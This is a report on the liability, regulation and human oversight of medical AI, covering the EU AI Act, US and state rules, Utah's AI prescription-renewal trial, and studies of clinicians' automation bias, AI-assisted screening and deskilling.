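Some reformers favour enterprise liability, under which one organisation pays for injuries that arise from its whole operation, regardless of which person was at fault. Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler proposed in 1994 that American hospitals should take over malpractice liability from the doctors who work in them. Applied to AI, this would make the hospital pay, since it can compare hundreds of patients' results and drop a bad product. The hospital could reclaim some of the money from the developer, unless it had given up that right by contract. David Vladeck suggested in 2014 that the companies behind a driverless car should share liability as a common enterprise, so that the victim needn't work out whose component failed. The same could apply to a diabetes system that one company trained and another built into the hospital's records.

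Strict liability would make an organisation pay for harm even if everybody took reasonable care. In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, which could include hospitals. A 2024 study by its research service discussed a mixture of strict and fault-based liability, and recommended a regulation covering software generally instead of a directive about AI. Covering software generally would avoid long arguments over whether a simple risk score counts as AI.

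No-fault schemes compensate injured patients outside the courts. Since 1974, New Zealand has used one to compensate people for accidents, including many injuries from medical treatment, and in return they generally can't sue for compensation. The US has a smaller scheme for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax on each dose. Maliha, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *The Milbank Quarterly*, include special no-fault systems among the options for medical AI, along with insurance and changes to the standard of care.

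The Italian bioethics committee's guarantee fund could work like the vaccine scheme. If doctors used a system a million times a year and it seriously injured 20 patients, a levy of $10 per use would pay each of them $500,000. The patient with the broken hip could be paid within months, and her doctor could explain what went wrong without worrying about a lawsuit.

A flat levy costs a careful developer as much as a careless one. The fund could charge more for systems that injure more people, but it would have to record which systems were involved in injuries. It would also have to decide which injuries AI had caused. If a doctor and an AI system both miss a tumour, the patient might qualify for compensation, while someone whose doctor missed a similar tumour without AI would still have to prove negligence. New Zealand avoids that unfairness by covering treatment injuries whether or not AI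 was involved, but a country that copied it would have to pay for far more than injuries caused by AI.

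## What human oversight do laws and professional bodies require?

Liability law mostly deals with harm after it happens, whereas regulators and professional bodies try to prevent it, usually by requiring that someone can check, correct or stop an AI system. Some of their rules are binding law, and breaking them can lead to a fine or a ban on a product. Others are guidance, which carries no penalty of its own, although a court or licensing board may treat it as evidence of what a careful doctor would do. A law can also require a manufacturer to make oversight possible without requiring any doctor to exercise it.

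### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The most detailed law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Its rule on human oversight, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces as amended in July 2026, is mainly addressed to manufacturers. They must supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people who oversee it can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For the thyroid tool described earlier, these would be roughly as follows:

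1. Understand what the tool can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it goes wrong. The endocrinologist should know, for example, if nobody has tested it on her make of ultrasound machine.
2. Remain aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret the output correctly, including how likely cancer is when the tool calls a nodule "highly suspicious".
4. Decide not to use the tool, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
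5. Intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

The fourth ability matters most when a doctor sees each result before anyone acts on it, while the fifth matters more when the AI acts by itself. In a retinal screening programme, for example, someone would have to be able to stop the algorithm from passing patients as healthy, and the patients would then need another way to get their eyes checked.

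The second item is weak. The manufacturer has to enable people to stay aware that they may rely on the system too much, which a warning in the manual and a slide in the training course might arguably achieve. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to show that doctors using the tool catch its mistakes. (The next section covers whether they do.)

Article 14 also doesn't require a person to approve each output. The oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a human on the loop may be enough. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The Act doesn't specify how many people must confirm a cancer diagnosis. The difference makes some sense, because a patient can usually have another test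 before treatment, but the identification rule shows that the legislators could set precise requirements when they wanted to.

### Which medical systems count as high-risk

The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Most AI devices need this assessment. Manufacturers may certify a few low-risk devices themselves, and these fall outside the high-risk category.

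This leaves out much of the AI that doctors use. A general-purpose LLM isn't a medical device if its developer doesn't intend it for diagnosis or treatment, even if doctors use it for those purposes. A risk score that a hospital builds for its own patients may also be left out, because EU device law lets hospitals make some devices for their own use without an outside assessment. One exception is software for sorting emergency patients by urgency, which the Act separately lists as high-risk.

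A hospital that turns a general chatbot into a diagnostic tool can legally become its "provider", with the duties of a manufacturer. The EU AI Act already required the original developer to cooperate with the new provider. Under this year's amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this includes supplying technical documents, disclosing known failures and allowing access for testing. The developer is exempt if it has clearly stated that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could put that statement in its terms of use, and the hospital would then have to meet a manufacturer's duties without the company's help.

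### What hospitals must do

The Act calls anyone who uses a system under their own authority a deployer. The definition, quoted by Taylor Wessing, covers people, companies and public bodies, so a hospital and a doctor with her own practice are both deployers. Under Article 26, as set out on ai-act-law.eu, deployers must follow the manufacturer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior doctor who needs a consultant's permission to override the software probably doesn't have the necessary authority.

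Deployers must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Staff at the English hospital trust described earlier complained that investigations left out such logs. The Act doesn't apply in England, but a rule like this would at least let investigators see what the software had recommended.

The biggest omission is that Article 26 sets no limit on how many results one person may review in a given time. It also leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources when they carry out the manufacturer's oversight measures. A regulator could argue that a radiologist with 200 scans an hour lacks the "necessary support", but the hospital could reply that it is free to decide its own staffing.

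The training requirements are also partly unsettled. A recital to the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that people who oversee AI systems need adequate AI literacy. The 2026 amendments, however, softened the general duty to train staff, so employers must now take measures to support staff in learning about AI but no longer have to ensure that they understand it sufficiently. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) justifies this change by citing the burden on smaller organisations. A hospital therefore doesn't have to guarantee that every nurse who reads an AI summary understands its limits, but it does need competent people to oversee its high-risk systems.

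National authorities will enforce these duties. The maximum fine for breaking them is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Each country decides whether and how much to fine public bodies, so a public hospital and a private one might face different penalties for the same failure.

### When the duties reach medical devices

None of these oversight duties applies to medical devices yet. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for these devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Systems that the Act lists as high-risk in their own right, such as emergency triage software, must comply from 2 December 2027.

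One reason for the delay is that manufacturers still don't have the technical standards that set out how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and are still developing the rest.

A system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly. But if it is intended for public authorities, the manufacturer and the user must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A private clinic that buys the thyroid tool in July 2028 could therefore keep using it indefinitely without the Act's oversight duties, as long as the manufacturer doesn't change the design significantly. This gives manufacturers a slight incentive not to improve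 a product, though customers may insist on improvements anyway.

The amendments could also change how the Act interacts with device law. Manufacturers had wanted to deal with AI requirements through device law alone, and the European Parliament had proposed something similar. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe complains that industrial AI won an exemption after pressure from Germany while medical devices did not. Manufacturers will have to satisfy both sets of rules, but by 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where it will limit the AI Act's requirements because device law already protects people at least as well. It can limit Article 14 in this way but not Article 26, so this would not affect hospitals' duties. It is unclear how much of Article 14 the Commission could drop, since device law requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error but has no article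 on human oversight.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a larger change, which would make device law the main framework for medical AI and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the proposal is before the Parliament and the Council. If they adopt it before August 2028, Article 14 in its present form may never apply to most medical devices.

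Critics think the rules are already putting patients at a disadvantage. ICT&health's *De EU AI Omnibus snijdt in deadlines, niet in bureaucratie*, a Dutch trade article, reports that OpenEvidence has been unavailable in Europe since April 2026 because, the company says, it can't realistically meet the obligations for high-risk systems. Those obligations were more than a year from taking effect when it left, so uncertainty about the law may have mattered as much as the law itself. Either way, if the platform improves doctors' decisions, those in Europe are worse off without it.

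The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since 2018, already requires some human involvement. Article 22 generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them if a computer made it alone. For decisions based on health data, the main exceptions are explicit consent and laws that serve a substantial public interest. European data protection authorities have said that human review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. A hospital that lets an algorithm decide which patients never see a specialist would have to consider these rules.

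### The American test for decision-support software

American federal law regulates AI products more than the doctors who use them. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from FDA device regulation. Software stays outside if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal such as an ECG.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
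3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The thyroid tool fails the first condition because it analyses an image, even if its output is well explained. The diabetes system that recommends insulin probably meets the first three conditions, so its status depends on the fourth. If the system displays only "start insulin", the doctor has nothing to review. But if it also reports that the patient's average blood sugar has stayed high for six months despite two drugs, and cites the guideline that advises insulin in that situation, the doctor can check each claim against the record and the guideline.

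In its guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026, the FDA explains how it interprets the conditions. Unlike the statute, the guidance isn't binding. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what data the software uses, how its algorithm works, how they tested it and what its limits are. Software for urgent decisions generally fails the fourth condition, because a doctor who has to act within minutes has no time to review the basis for its recommendations.

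The main change in January concerned software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 version, such software counted as a device, while software that listed several options could be exempt. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This removes an incentive for developers to add a second, worse treatment just to stay unregulated. But a doctor in a hurry may be more likely to accept a recommendation without thinking if it is the only one shown.

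The fourth condition has two weaknesses as a form of oversight. It concerns what the doctor could review, and no one has to check that she does. A doctor can also follow every step of a recommendation and still miss what is wrong with it. In the insulin case, the doctor might confirm the blood tests and the guideline without learning that the system was less accurate for people of her patient's ethnic background. LLMs make such problems harder to spot, since they can produce a plausible explanation, with citations, that may not reflect how they arrived at the answer.

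Developers decide whether their software meets the test, without applying to anyone. If the FDA disagrees, it can send a warning or go to court to stop sales. Software that counts as a device doesn't necessarily need a doctor's approval for each result. In 2018 the FDA authorised a retinal screening system that gives a result without a clinician interpreting the image.

Other federal rules apply alongside the FDA's, but Conteh and colleagues found that no single body has authority over an AI product from development to daily use. They identify four main gaps in American regulation: unclear accountability, poor monitoring after approval, weak protection against bias, and differences in what large and small hospitals can manage.

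### State laws that reserve decisions for people

States license doctors and regulate much of health insurance, and some have used these powers to require a human decision. The table shows four examples.

| Law | Whom it binds | What a person must do | In force since | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Health plans and insurers | A doctor or other competent licensed professional makes any decision to deny, delay or change care as medically unnecessary | January 2025 | State insurance regulators |
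| Arizona HB 2175 | Health insurers | A medical director personally reviews denials that involve medical judgement | July 2026 | State insurance regulator |
| Texas SB 1188 | Health practitioners | A practitioner who uses AI in diagnosis reviews the records it creates | September 2025 | Fines of $5,000 to $250,000 per violation, and action against licences |
| Illinois HB 1806 | Anyone offering therapy | A licensed professional reviews and approves treatment plans written by AI, and AI makes no therapeutic decisions itself | August 2025 | Fines of up to $10,000 per violation |

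The California and Arizona laws are deliberately one-sided. They let an insurer's software approve a hip replacement by itself but require a person to make any refusal. That makes sense if a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money while a wrong refusal leaves a patient in pain. The same reasoning could apply inside a hospital. An algorithm that sends a healthy person to an eye specialist wastes an appointment, but a sick person it fails to refer may lose her sight, so the case for human review would be stronger for negative results. However, negative results are far more common, and reviewing them all would remove much of the saving from using the algorithm.

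The Illinois law goes furthest, because it forbids some uses of AI no matter how well they work. It may protect people in a crisis from a bad chatbot, but it may also leave someone on a six-month waiting list with nothing, or with a general chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy.

None of the four laws specifies how long a review should take or what the reviewer must look at. Some may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

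### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah has relaxed the requirement for human approval. A state office for AI policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend certain rules for a company that wants to test a product if the company agrees to provide safeguards and data. In January 2026 Utah announced such an agreement with Doctronic, which runs an AI doctor service, to let its system renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions.

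The patient must be in Utah and already have a prescription for the drug. The system checks the prescription history, asks the questions a doctor might ask, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the patient to a human doctor. The trial initially covered about 190 common medicines and excluded injections, drugs for attention deficit disorder and painkillers with a risk of abuse. Each renewal cost $4. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance for the AI system.

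In the trial, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the system can renew drugs in that class without a doctor approving each one. If the doctors found no dangerous renewals among the 250, a true rate much above 1.2% would be unlikely, because even at 1.2% the chance of seeing none would be only about 5% (0.988 to the power of 250). But the reviews couldn't rule out a rate of 1%, which in a class with 10,000 renewals a year would mean about 100 dangerous ones. Because 250 reviews can reveal a bad system but can't prove that a system is very safe, monitoring after that point is essential.

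When the system launched, evidence of its accuracy came mainly from the company. In the company's study, the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Urgent care is a different task from renewing a drug that someone has taken for years, and agreement with a clinician doesn't prove that either was right. The results that matter for Utah are whether fewer patients run out of medicine and how often the system renews a drug that a doctor would have stopped.

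There is a good case for trying AI prescription renewals. Many renewals are routine, and a patient who can't get an appointment may stop taking her blood pressure tablets. But the American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, warned that AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients and doctors. One risk is missing an overdue kidney test, which a doctor sometimes notices only when renewing a prescription. The system can check for this only if its designers thought to include it.

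It is also unclear how far a state can authorise AI prescribing on its own. Federal law requires a prescription to come from a practitioner licensed by law. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as such a practitioner if the state authorised it and the FDA had cleared it.

### Italy, Britain, Australia and the WHO

Article 7 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since October 2025, permits AI to support prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, but always leaves the decision to the medical profession. It also requires AI systems to be reliable and to be periodically checked and updated. The article sets no fine of its own, so a breach would probably matter mainly in a malpractice claim or a disciplinary case.

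Practice falls short of this principle. Avvenire reports that more than six in ten Italian specialists use AI tools, often without direction from their institution, and that they mostly use uncertified platforms. A doctor who pastes a case into a chatbot at home still makes the decision, as the law requires, but nobody has checked the tool, and the hospital may not know the doctor used it.

Britain has no general AI law, and its device regulator reviews medical AI under existing device rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of the European rule on automated decisions with a looser one, but kept tight limits on significant decisions that use health data without meaningful human involvement. The General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, tells them that they remain responsible for the decisions they take when they use AI. This is guidance on existing duties,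 but the council can suspend or strike off a doctor who seriously breaches them. Under NHS England guidance, when software listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, clinicians review the draft before it enters the record.

Ahpra, Australia's regulator of health professions, takes a similar position in guidance from 2024. Practitioners must apply their own judgement to anything an AI system produces. They don't need to understand the software's technical details, but should know enough to use it safely, including its purpose and limits. Australia's device regulator exempts some decision-support software on conditions close to the American ones. The software must not analyse images or signals directly, must only support recommendations to health professionals, and must not be intended to replace their judgement. That last condition depends on the manufacturer's intention. The American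 test is harder to satisfy with a disclaimer, because it depends on whether the professional can see the basis of the advice.

The World Health Organization published guidance in January 2024 on LLMs and similar models that also handle images, sound or video. The guidance is not binding, and many of its recommendations are for governments and developers. The WHO had already said in 2021 that people should remain in control of medical decisions. The 2024 guidance adds that independent auditors should assess the effects of such models once they are in large-scale use, and publish the results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. Such an audit could find the weakness in the diabetes system.

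### What patients have to be told

Rules on telling patients about AI vary more than rules on oversight. The AI Act requires deployers to tell people when certain high-risk systems help to make decisions about them, and gives those people a right to an explanation. But both provisions cover only the systems that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage software. If a patient's scan is processed by an AI tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, the patient has neither right under the Act. Italy's Law 132 gives such a patient the right to know that AI was used.

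Texas requires practitioners who use AI in diagnosis to tell patients. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires messages to patients about their health that were written by generative AI to state that AI produced them and explain how to reach a human. The clinic can omit this notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. California treats human review as a substitute for disclosure, which is reasonable only if the review is thorough, and patients can't tell whether it was.

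Ahpra advises Australian practitioners to tell patients about AI and to get consent before software records a consultation, because recording someone without consent can be a crime in some states.

In 2026 AI may summarise the record, draft the letter and check the prescription, and a patient who gets a notice about each use will soon stop reading them. Disclosure is most useful when the patient can act on it, for example by asking whether the doctor agrees with the software or requesting a second opinion. In the thyroid case, hearing the doctor say "the software flagged this as suspicious, but I disagree" would help the patient much more than a sentence on the consent form.

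### What medical associations ask of doctors

The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, published an ethics paper on AI in 2026. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) reports that the paper has three main themes: the patient-physician relationship, the physician's independent judgement, and competence. The ACP says physicians should use AI to support their judgement rather than defer to its output, and should look for bias themselves. It warns that overreliance could erode diagnostic and clinical skills, particularly among trainees and less experienced doctors.

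On disclosure, it leaves room for judgement about each patient but recommends "erring on the side of disclosure", because AI is new and many patients are worried about it. This is firmer than its earlier position. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care*, Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues (2024) wrote for the ACP that patients and clinicians should be made aware "when possible" that AI tools were probably in use. But they put more weight on others' duties, writing that developers must be accountable for how their models perform and calling for a coordinated federal strategy with a way to report harm.

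The American Medical Association's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (August 2026) names five lasting responsibilities of physicians, including clinical judgement, trust through human connection, and the responsible use of technology. Physicians remain responsible for weighing evidence and risks in light of each patient's circumstances and goals. The association also wants the profession to preserve the independent expertise doctors need to judge and oversee AI. Unlike the ACP, it doesn't ask physicians to tell patients when they use AI. It is also more open to change, since it expects doctors to help decide which work other staff, patients or technology can safely take over.

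The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, revised its position in October 2025. It also prefers the term "augmented" intelligence, meaning AI that assists physicians without replacing their judgement, and it wants a physician to stay in the loop. That is stricter than Article 14, which allows looser arrangements where the risk is low.

None of these associations can fine a hospital or withdraw a product, and they say little about how oversight should work in practice. The ACP does recommend that hospitals scale their checks to the clinical risk and include patients in decisions about oversight. But a radiologist who wanted to follow all three positions would still not know whether to read a scan before seeing the AI's result, how many scans she can properly review in an hour, or how often to work without the software to keep up her skills. The American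 Medical Association's *Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine* acknowledges that its framework is meant to lay a foundation for later work "rather than prescribe detailed approaches for implementation today". It gives physicians the task of defining where human oversight remains essential, but doesn't yet name any decision that requires it.

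## Does a clinician's review make AI-assisted decisions better?

Rules that require a clinician to review an AI system's output protect patients only if the clinician notices when the output is wrong. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that reviewers don't always notice, because they have biases of their own. Researchers have tested reviewers by planting errors in AI advice and measuring how much the errors worsen their decisions. They have also compared clinicians who use AI with clinicians who don't and, less often, with the AI working alone.

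### Following wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting a grade for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

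| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI's suggestion was misleading. Inexperienced radiologists were especially prone to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a clinic would lead to needless tests and worry.

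These figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary screening. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 images, a far higher error rate than an AI system in clinical use would have, and no patient's health depended on the answers. The radiologists also saw a suggestion for every image, so they might have got some of those 12 wrong even without the misleading suggestions.

A smaller study from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. Among the scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI and only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable either way. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so experience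 may not protect readers as completely as these results suggest.

Written advice can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in 2025. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on LLMs, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole 14-point difference came from the three altered cases, the doctors lost about 28 points on each.

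Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. It also compared wrong AI advice with correct AI advice and had no group without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that partly fills this gap. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made their decisions less accurate than they were without AI.

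Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued in reply to the trial by Qazi and colleagues that bad information from any source makes physicians less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a supporting experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell about equally in both cases. So automation bias may be partly an ordinary willingness to take advice. It is still a risk, because one flawed LLM can mislead doctors in many hospitals at once.

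### When the AI misses something

Clinicians may also look less carefully when the AI finds nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which ten people who read mammograms for Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI while researchers tracked their eye movements. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may be smaller in practice. It still suggests that clinicians who know the AI found nothing don't give a truly independent second reading.

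Some failures are almost impossible to see from a single case. Hundreds of American hospitals used the commercial Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays at one health system, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could dismiss the false alerts, but reviewing alerts couldn't reveal the missed cases because the model had raised no alert for them.

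### Do explanations help?

If doctors could see how an AI system reached its answer, they might catch more of its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists and 20 real cases. Each case had a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other groups received GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

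The radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. The single diagnosis and the ranked list produced much smaller gains, which could have been due to chance. Worryingly, when GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list chose that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 25% to 31% for the other two formats. Perhaps seeing five ranked possibilities makes radiologists think the alternatives have already been considered.

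Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct an LLM's errors. But the radiologists in their study may have done better because they got better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning, 75% when it gave a single diagnosis and 65% when it gave a list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better in an analysis that adjusted for this difference. The reasoning had no significant effect when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, but that comparison left out the cases where the format was most likely to matter. It therefore can't show whether the reasoning itself helped. Radiologists who saw the reasoning also followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis.

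An explanation may not reflect how the software reached its answer, and *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that two methods can explain the same prediction in contradictory ways. A persuasive explanation may make doctors trust the system more without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Showing them an estimate of how likely each answer is to be correct may work better. Such estimates raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint on one of the remedies covered in the next section.

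### Live consultations and busy clinics

In a consultation, the doctor has to find out the facts as well as interpret them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients, whose conditions were deliberately hard to diagnose. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors could name up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it.

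When doctors could see the assistant's main suggestion and it was wrong, their first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. In the other consultations, the researchers ran the assistant in the background, where doctors couldn't see it, and the match rate for wrong suggestions was 38.8%. Many doctors were therefore making the same mistake as the AI without seeing its suggestion. The remaining 17 percentage points may reflect automation bias, though the difference was not statistically significant.

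The gain in accuracy is probably larger than doctors would see in practice, because those without the assistant weren't allowed to look anything up. The paper's affiliations also include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist as usual. The chatbot asked about symptoms, suggested a diagnosis and tests, and wrote a report for the specialist. Patients who used it by themselves had consultations averaging 3.1 minutes instead of 4.4, and found it easier to communicate with the doctor.

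Tao and colleagues also checked whether the specialists were copying the chatbot. They tested whether a computer program could distinguish notes by doctors who had received the chatbot's reports from notes by doctors who hadn't, and the program did little better than chance. The two groups' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ detectably either.

This is reassuring, particularly because it comes from ordinary clinics, but copying could be hard to detect this way. If the chatbot usually suggests what the doctor would have written anyway, a copied note looks the same as one written independently. The chatbot's diagnosis agreed with the doctor's in about two-thirds of the cases the researchers compared, and in most of the rest the doctor had recorded no diagnosis. The specialists also spent an average of only 15 seconds reading each report. A stricter test would count how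 many of the errors in the reports reached the notes.

### Clinicians, AI and the two together

Even if a clinician catches some of an AI system's errors, the two together may do worse than the AI alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran the trial that started much of this debate, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4, in addition to their usual reference sources. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

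The physicians gained almost nothing from access to a tool that was better than they were at this task. Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial did not test these explanations. The result also depends on the task. Someone had already examined each patient, picked out the relevant findings and written them down, so GPT-4 did not have to. Cusacovich and colleagues note that GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks in a later trial.

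Other fields show a similar pattern. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

This is consistent with the review by Strong and colleagues described earlier, in which most studies found that clinicians did better with AI than without it. Both findings would hold if, for example, a clinician were right in 70 cases out of 100, the AI in 90 and the two together in 80. For a hospital that has no AI, the relevant comparison is between 70 and 80. For one that is thinking of removing the clinician, it is between 80 and 90.

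*Augmentation or erosion?* offers a plausible but untested reason why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a spot that software marks on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking an LLM's conclusion that a patient has a rare inflammatory disease takes nearly as much work as making the diagnosis from scratch. A doctor without time for that has to decide largely on trust whether to accept the answer.

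### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence from real care comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each mammogram, or two if its score was among the highest.

| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
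|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

For every 10,000 women screened, this would mean about 14 more cancers found and 44% less reading work for radiologists. The number of cancers that appeared between screenings met the trial's standard for being no worse than before. This matters because the number might have risen if the AI had led radiologists to overlook dangerous tumours.

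The results of Dratsch and colleagues' experiments and of the MASAI trial can both be right. Radiologists may well follow the software's wrong suggestions, but they can still find more cancers overall if it is usually right. However, some of the extra cancers found in MASAI might never have harmed anyone, and the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer. It also tested only one AI system in one country's screening programme.

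The MASAI trial supports using AI with radiologists over using radiologists without AI. It does not show that the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the AI alone. Justifying the removal of radiologists would require a different trial.

### Loss of skill

AI also improves results in colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen during the examination. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. Hospitals then started using such software routinely, and in 2025 Budzyń and colleagues asked how doctors who were used to it performed without it.

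A study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres had done without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the examinations done in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those done in the three months after. That is a drop of about one-fifth, and some of the growths they missed might later have become cancer.

The study was not randomised, so the patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones, and it was too short to rule out seasonal changes. Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have been paying less attention rather than losing a skill, in which case they might recover quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, which searched the literature up to August 2026, found no other study that directly measured how doctors perform without AI after getting used to it. Deskilling in medicine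 is therefore a reasonable worry, but the only direct evidence for it is this one suggestive study.

More recent work offers arguments but no new measurements. In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) expect software to handle common conditions well and rare ones badly, so automating the easy cases would leave clinicians with only the hardest. They think clinicians would then gradually lose their expertise. A radiologist who no longer sees hundreds of normal scans might find it harder to recognise a subtly abnormal one.

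Lost skill would harm patients whenever the AI is unavailable, for example during a cyberattack. It would also make doctors worse at reviewing the AI's output, because a doctor who can no longer find an adenoma unaided is unlikely to notice one that the software missed.

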